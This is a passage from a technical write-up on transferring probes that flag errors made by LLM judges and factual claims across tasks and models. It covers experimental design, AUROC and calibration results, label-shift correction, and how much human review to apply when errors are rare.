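| Type of task | Datasets | What the judge decides |
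|---|---|---|
| Fact verification | FEVER, VitaminC | whether the evidence supports the claim |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | whether a model's solution has the right answer |
| Code | LiveCodeBench, BigCodeBench | whether a model's program passes its tests |
| Common sense | Winogrande, CommonsenseQA | whether a proposed answer is right |

At least two datasets per task type are needed to distinguish an effect of the task from an effect of FEVER. VERDI's matrix could not separate the two. The judges should receive the same general instructions for all eight datasets, so that differences in prompting don't affect the comparison.

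Each comparison should use targets that resemble neither source. To compare fact verification with mathematics, for example, researchers would test probes trained on each using the code and common-sense datasets. Each type has two sources and four targets, giving eight transferred scores per judge. News summaries would be a useful extra target, but they are too similar to fact verification to decide the result.

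Each source dataset could supply 200 right and 200 wrong verdicts for training, and each target dataset 300 of each for testing. Half of each group should be YES verdicts and half NO, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising the verdict. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time, collecting 500 errors takes about 5,000 verdicts per dataset, or 40,000 per judge across eight datasets. It takes more if the errors are mostly YES verdicts or mostly NO verdicts. Errors can also be much rarer than 10%. In Srey and colleagues' data, only about 29 of the 637 claims that Gemma made about books were wrong.

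Researchers should test the claim on at least three judges from different families, because a source that works for one model may fail for another. They should also test trace features and hidden states separately, because the best source may differ between them.

Researchers should choose the layer, the token and the penalty on large weights using only source data, and should state how they scale the features. Srey and colleagues use the mean and standard deviation of the training examples, which requires no target data. A second analysis could use the target's own mean and standard deviation. Researchers should report the ordinary AUROC as the main result, without flipping reversed rankings.

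Researchers can draw 20 training sets from each source, fit a probe to each set, and report the average and spread of the probes' scores. The test items should stay the same throughout.

**Paired intervals.** The main quantity is the difference in AUROC between two sources on the same target. To estimate its uncertainty:

1. Draw a random sample of the test items, with replacement, as large as the original test set. If several items share an article or a programming problem, draw them as a group.
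2. Score the probes from both sources on this sample and record the difference in AUROC.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

With 300 right and 300 wrong verdicts, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.022, so a difference of 0.05 should be detectable when averaged over several targets. A confidence interval based on this error accounts for the choice of test items but not the choice of datasets. Two datasets per type are enough to show a disagreement, but too few to predict how a third would behave.

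**Baselines.** The untrained scores should include the probability of the verdict token, the length of the trace, and step-verdict alignment with a fixed positive sign. The text-only classifier described above should be tested on the same transfers as the probes.

### Results for and against the hypothesis

Researchers should decide before the experiment how large an advantage would matter in practice, such as 0.05. The hypothesis would gain strong support if FEVER and VitaminC each beat the sources of every other type by about that much, on most targets and with most judges, and the paired intervals excluded zero. The probes would also have to beat the untrained scores and the text-only classifier, because fact verification could be the best source tested and still not be worth using.

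If probes trained on FEVER transfer well and those trained on VitaminC don't, the advantage is probably specific to FEVER. If both do well on ordinary samples but lose their lead when right and wrong verdicts are balanced, the lead probably came from the mix of labels. If the advantage appears only on news summaries, that would mean that similar tasks transfer well to each other, which is a weaker claim than saying that fact verification produces the most generalisable features.

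The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be a small difference with a narrow interval. For example, a difference of 0.01 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.04 would exclude an advantage of 0.05. The same difference with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12 would be inconclusive.

The judge checks something in all eight datasets, so the experiment can't show whether probes transfer better when trained on checking than on answering. A follow-up could have the models answer the mathematics, code and common-sense questions, then train probes on those answers. If the probes trained on checking transferred better than these for every type of task, the checking format would matter more than the factual content.

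## Using a transferred probe with few or no target labels

A user with new, unlabelled outputs needs a score that ranks the likely errors first and a threshold for choosing which outputs a person should check. A transferred probe can provide both, but it may rank outputs no better than a score that needs no training, and the threshold can be badly wrong even if the ranking is good.

### From short answers to long texts

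Srey and colleagues fitted linear probes to about 7,000 short answers pooled from their seven benchmarks. They then asked three models to write about 500 people, places, works and events in nine domains. A Gemini model split the texts into single factual claims, and GPT-5.4-mini labelled each claim as right or wrong.

The rival probes were trained on 256 labelled claims from one domain, a set of biographies. The other eight domains were new to every probe. The untrained scores included entropy, where a high value always counts as a sign of error, and semantic entropy, which measures how much five sampled answers differ in meaning. The table gives average AUROCs over the eight new domains.

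| Score | Training labels | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | none | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy | none | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Ten highest probabilities at every layer | benchmarks | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Internal Variance | benchmarks | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Last hidden state | benchmarks | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Internal Variance | biographies | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.661 |
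| Last hidden state | biographies | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |

Transferred probes do not clearly outperform plain entropy. Srey and colleagues tried six benchmark-trained scores, including two averages of several probes. For each model, the best of the six is ahead of entropy by less than 0.01, which is about the size of the standard errors. A user without labels also can't tell which probe will be best. The probe that uses the ten highest probabilities is the best one on Qwen, but on Llama the same features score 0.053 below entropy. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of detectors on small models, likewise found that rankings changed between model families, and it advises retesting a detector on the model in use.

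Probes trained on entropy alone transferred badly between benchmarks, probably because they often learned the wrong sign. Fixing the sign in advance avoids that mistake, though the outputs in the two experiments also differ.

The averages hide large differences between domains. These are the AUROCs for Qwen.

| Domain | Claims labelled wrong | Entropy | Benchmark probe (ten highest probabilities) | Biography probe (last hidden state) |
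|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other biographies | 33% | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.647 |
| Artworks | 14% | 0.686 | 0.664 | 0.647 |
| Books | 11% | 0.617 | 0.641 | 0.563 |
| Cities | 28% | 0.727 | 0.665 | 0.644 |
| Events | 11% | 0.571 | 0.618 | 0.573 |
| Inventions | 13% | 0.710 | 0.730 | 0.616 |
| Landmarks | 16% | 0.692 | 0.693 | 0.613 |
| Movies | 23% | 0.763 | 0.801 | 0.656 |

The biography probe does worse than entropy in seven of the eight domains, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because the standard of correctness changed along with the subjects. GPT-5.4-mini had reference evidence only for the training biographies, where it was instructed to reject any claim that the evidence did not fully support. It marked 67% of Qwen's claims in those biographies as wrong, against 33% in the other set of biographies.

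Labels were much more useful on the domain they came from. On the training biographies, Qwen's hidden-state probe scored 0.648 with 64 labels, 0.724 with 128 and 0.782 with 256, while entropy scored 0.669. With 256 labels, Gemma's probe scored 0.741 against entropy's 0.691, but Llama's scored only 0.661 against 0.756. Llama's Internal Variance probe did better, at 0.774, but it scored 0.775 when trained on benchmarks alone, so the biography labels added nothing.

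The experiment does not show which source task is best. Srey and colleagues trained separate Internal Variance probes on question answering, verification and multiple choice, but they report results only for the average of the three probes' predictions. On Qwen, this average scored 0.649, below the 0.681 of a single probe trained on the pooled data. On the other two models, it scored slightly higher than the pooled probe.

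### Features from a second model

Srey and colleagues also tried a method for when the internal states of the model that wrote the claims are unavailable. They passed the finished claims through a different open model, which they call a surrogate, and applied probes trained on benchmarks to the surrogate's features.

For claims written by Qwen-3-8B, features from the smaller Qwen-3-4B worked about as well as the original model's. Internal Variance scored 0.687 with the surrogate and 0.681 with the original, and Lookback Ratio scored 0.659 with the surrogate and 0.614 with the original. Gemma was a worse surrogate for the same claims, scoring 0.643 with Internal Variance and 0.441 with Lookback Ratio, which fell to 0.352 on films. The difference in family between Gemma and Qwen does not explain this by itself, since Qwen-3-4B worked well on Gemma's claims, where Internal Variance scored 0.629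 with Qwen-3-4B's features and 0.591 with Gemma's own.

A surrogate probably detects claims that are unlikely under a second model, which is useful when that model and the original make different mistakes. It can't detect the original model's uncertainty. In principle the method extends to text from commercial models, but in this test both models that wrote the text were open, and the probes scored factual claims rather than a judge's verdicts.

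### Judges on two new benchmarks

Radharapu and colleagues tested transfer for judges that choose the better of two responses. They trained each probe on 4,000 examples from the PPE dataset. Half the examples had one objectively correct response, for example in mathematics or coding, and half were labelled by human preference. They then applied the probes to JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and to RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs and focuses on chat.

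They compared the probe with the judge's stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that the judge gives with its verdict. The table shows their results averaged over six judges.

| | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 66% | 88% |
| ECE of the transferred probe | 0.085 | 0.129 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.162 | 0.040 |

The probe's probabilities stayed well calibrated on JudgeBench, where the judges' accuracy was almost the same as on the training dataset, roughly 66%. On RewardBench the judges were right far more often. A probe whose scores still averaged 0.66 there would have an ECE of at least 0.22. The actual ECE was 0.129, so the scores must have risen on the easier pairs, but not enough to match the judges' accuracy. Stated confidence had the advantage on RewardBench, because a judge that is nearly always confident looks well calibrated when it is nearly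 always right.

Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and suggest that this suits uses where a false "correct" is a serious error. But consistently low scores only mean that more verdicts go to review, which a user could achieve with any score by moving the threshold. The choice of training loss, the quantity minimised in fitting, had a similar effect. For the Llama 70B judge, replacing squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression, reduced ECE on RewardBench from 0.120 to 0.065 but raised it on JudgeBench from 0.062 to 0.218.

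A probe can also be well calibrated and still rank verdicts poorly. On JudgeBench, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges. If a judge is right 66% of the time, a score of 0.66 for every verdict is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Among the six detection methods in *HalluScan* (2026), the one with the best AUROC was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.390, and the best-calibrated method, with an ECE of 0.083, came fourth on AUROC.

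### Correcting for a different error rate

Fitting a probe sets its constant, b, so that the average score matches the share of correct outputs in the source data. If errors are rarer on the target task, the constant is wrong even if the weights are right, and AUROC does not detect this error.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, give a correction that follows from Bayes' rule. Let e be the probe's probability that an output is wrong, p the error rate in the source data and q the error rate on the target. Then

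corrected e = e(q/p) / [e(q/p) + (1 − e)(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Suppose 20% of the source outputs were wrong, 5% of the target outputs are wrong, and the probe gives an output an error probability of 0.40. The ratio for wrong outputs is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, and the ratio for right ones is 0.95/0.80 = 1.19. So

corrected e = 0.40 × 0.25 / (0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 1.19) = 0.10 / 0.81 ≈ 0.12

For a probe that predicts correctness, this is the same as adding 1.56 to b. If 5% of the target outputs are wrong, a probe trained on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs needs a larger correction, which changes a predicted error probability of 0.50 to 0.05.

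The correction is valid only if the two tasks differ in error rate alone. Wrong outputs must have the same distribution of features on both tasks, and so must right outputs. This is plausible when the same judge, with the same prompt, is given similar but easier documents, but much less plausible for a move from Wikipedia claims to résumés.

AUROC is a partial check, because it would stay the same, apart from sampling error, if only the error rate changed. The FEVER-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.796 on FEVER and 0.623 on SummEval, so the two probably differ in more than error rate. The correction can hold only if AUROC is stable, but a stable AUROC does not prove that the correction holds.

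The user also needs to know q, which Alexandari and colleagues estimate without labels. Their method starts with the source error rate, corrects every target score, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new rate, and repeats until the rate stops changing. The probe must be well calibrated on the source task, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the probe must also be reasonably accurate. Many transferred probes meet neither condition. For example, if extra hedging words lower every score on the new task, the method will estimate a higher error rate even if the true rate is unchanged.

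Labelling a random sample is safer. If 10 of 200 sampled outputs are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%. Across that interval, the corrected probability in the example ranges from about 0.07 to 0.21, which is wide but still well below 0.40.

### What a threshold costs when errors are rare

A fixed threshold has a related problem. Suppose it catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 17% of correct outputs. The share of flagged outputs that are really wrong, called precision, is

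precision = 0.70π / [0.70π + 0.17(1 − π)]

where π is the error rate. These are the results for 1,000 outputs.

| Error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 of 200 | 136 | 51% |
| 5% | 35 of 50 | 162 | 18% |

At the lower error rate, fewer than one in five flagged outputs contain an error, compared with one in two at the higher rate, even though the probe separates right from wrong outputs equally well in both cases.

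Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured such a fall outside language models. Their detector used sudden moves in share-index futures to identify economic announcements, and they checked its results against the official calendar. Precision averaged 0.955 on two sets of dates when announcements were common. On a set where only about a tenth of the dates had one, it was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that the formula predicts. Huang and colleagues conclude that the rates of hits and false alarms carry over between settings while precision does not. But their counts imply that the detector found 90% of the announcements on one set of dates and about 66% on another, so the hit rate may not carry over either.

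A detector can have a high AUROC but low precision when the tokens it looks for are rare. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports a detector for the first tokens of false passages, which make up only 2.4% of all tokens. Its AUROC was 0.895, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision over all thresholds, was 0.362.

Catching 70% of errors at a 17% false-alarm rate is also more than most transferred probes achieve. This performance requires an AUROC of about 0.85 if the scores of right and wrong outputs are normally distributed with equal spread. The next table uses the same assumption and a 5% error rate.

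| AUROC | False alarms when catching 70% of errors | Precision at that threshold | Errors caught by reviewing the 10% of outputs with the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 54% | 6% | 19% |
| 0.68 | 45% | 8% | 25% |
| 0.76 | 32% | 10% | 36% |
| 0.85 | 17% | 18% | 52% |

The first three rows correspond roughly to the FEVER-trained probe on SummEval, entropy on Qwen's claims, and the FEVER-trained probe on the company's data. None could safely replace human review, but all could help reviewers decide which outputs to check, since reviewing a random 10% of outputs would catch only 10% of the errors. Choosing a share of outputs to review, rather than a probability threshold, also requires no labels or calibrated scores.

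### Detectors that reproduce their training data

Some detectors mark passages instead of returning a score, so the user has no constant or threshold to adjust. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested several of these detectors on 6,461 texts in which people had marked the unsupported passages. The fine-tuned detectors tended to mark about as much text as was marked in their training data, whatever the new texts were like.

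The PsiloQA detector was trained on examples of which 96% contained an error. On a question-answering dataset where about 33% of the words were unsupported, its average precision was 0.46 and it found 92% of the unsupported text. On another dataset, where 4% of the words were unsupported, its precision was 0.05. A detector trained on the RAGTruth collection instead missed more of the unsupported text where such text was common. It found 84% of the unsupported text in RAGTruth's own summaries, where 3% of the words were unsupported, but 42% in a set of older summaries, where 47% were.

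Besides their error rates, these datasets differ in the rules their annotators followed, and the older summaries came from much weaker models. Huang and Lane also did not test probes on hidden states, but their advice applies to probes too. The training data should reflect the error rate expected in use, or the user should correct for the difference explicitly, because balancing right and wrong examples is not enough.

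### Review with labels from the same task

Qi and colleagues tested VERDI with labels from the target task. They fitted it to GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on each of the company's criteria and chose the threshold that maximises the share of errors caught minus the share of correct verdicts flagged. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

| Criterion | Judge's accuracy | Verdicts flagged | Errors caught | Flagged verdicts that were wrong |
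|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about the applicant | 83.0% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 69% |
| Job details | 83.7% | 22.9% | 87.7% | 62% |
| Skill relevance | 88.3% | 22.2% | 79.3% | 42% |

The unflagged verdicts were 95% to 97% accurate. Reviewers would find errors in roughly half or more of the flagged verdicts, a far higher share than with the transferred probes in the previous table at a 5% error rate. Part of the difference comes from the company's higher error rates, which were between 12% and 17%.

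The figures for the first criterion look optimistic. Catching 71.1% of errors while flagging 17.6% of verdicts implies a false-alarm rate of about 7%. A score that only divided verdicts into flagged and unflagged at those rates would have an AUROC of 0.82, but the reported AUROC is 0.726. One possible reason is that Qi and colleagues chose the threshold on the same verdicts they used to test it. It is safer to choose the threshold on one labelled sample and test it on another.

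These results don't show how the same thresholds would work after transfer. Qi and colleagues report only AUROC for the FEVER-trained probe, so its false-alarm rate on the company's verdicts is unknown.

### Transfer, relabel or use an untrained score

The number of labels of the rarer kind matters more than the total. Qwen's biography claims were unusually informative because a third were right and two thirds wrong, so 128 labels included about 42 right claims. At a 5% error rate, 128 labels would include only six or seven errors. Comparing two scores also requires enough errors. With 10 wrong outputs and 190 right ones, an AUROC of 0.68 has a standard error of nearly 0.10, which is too large to distinguish a useful score from a useless one. With 50 wrong and 200 right, the standard error falls to about 0.045.

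When only the judge changes, a transferred probe is a better choice than an untrained score such as token probability, which can do worse than chance. On SummEval and FEVER, the token probabilities of the three Qwen judges had AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.49, while the probe transferred from GPT-4.1-mini scored at least 0.66.

A reasonable rule is therefore:

1. With no target labels, use a transferred probe if the task and prompt closely match the source and the probe has already beaten untrained scores in a similar transfer. Otherwise, use an untrained score with a direction fixed in advance, such as entropy for factual claims or step-verdict alignment for a judge's trace. In both cases, review a fixed share of the outputs and don't treat the scores as probabilities.
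2. With a random sample that contains fewer than about 50 errors, keep the same ranking and use the labels to estimate the error rate and set the threshold. As *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detectors, points out, untrained uncertainty scores usually need this step too.
3. With at least 50 errors and 50 correct outputs, fit a new probe on the target task and compare it with the transferred probe and the untrained score on examples that it has not seen. Keep whichever ranks best, then use Platt scaling on target labels if the decision needs probabilities.

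At a 5% error rate, the third step requires labelling about 1,000 randomly chosen outputs. Labelling the lowest-scoring outputs first finds errors faster, but that sample overstates the error rate, so the user should estimate the rate from a separate random sample.
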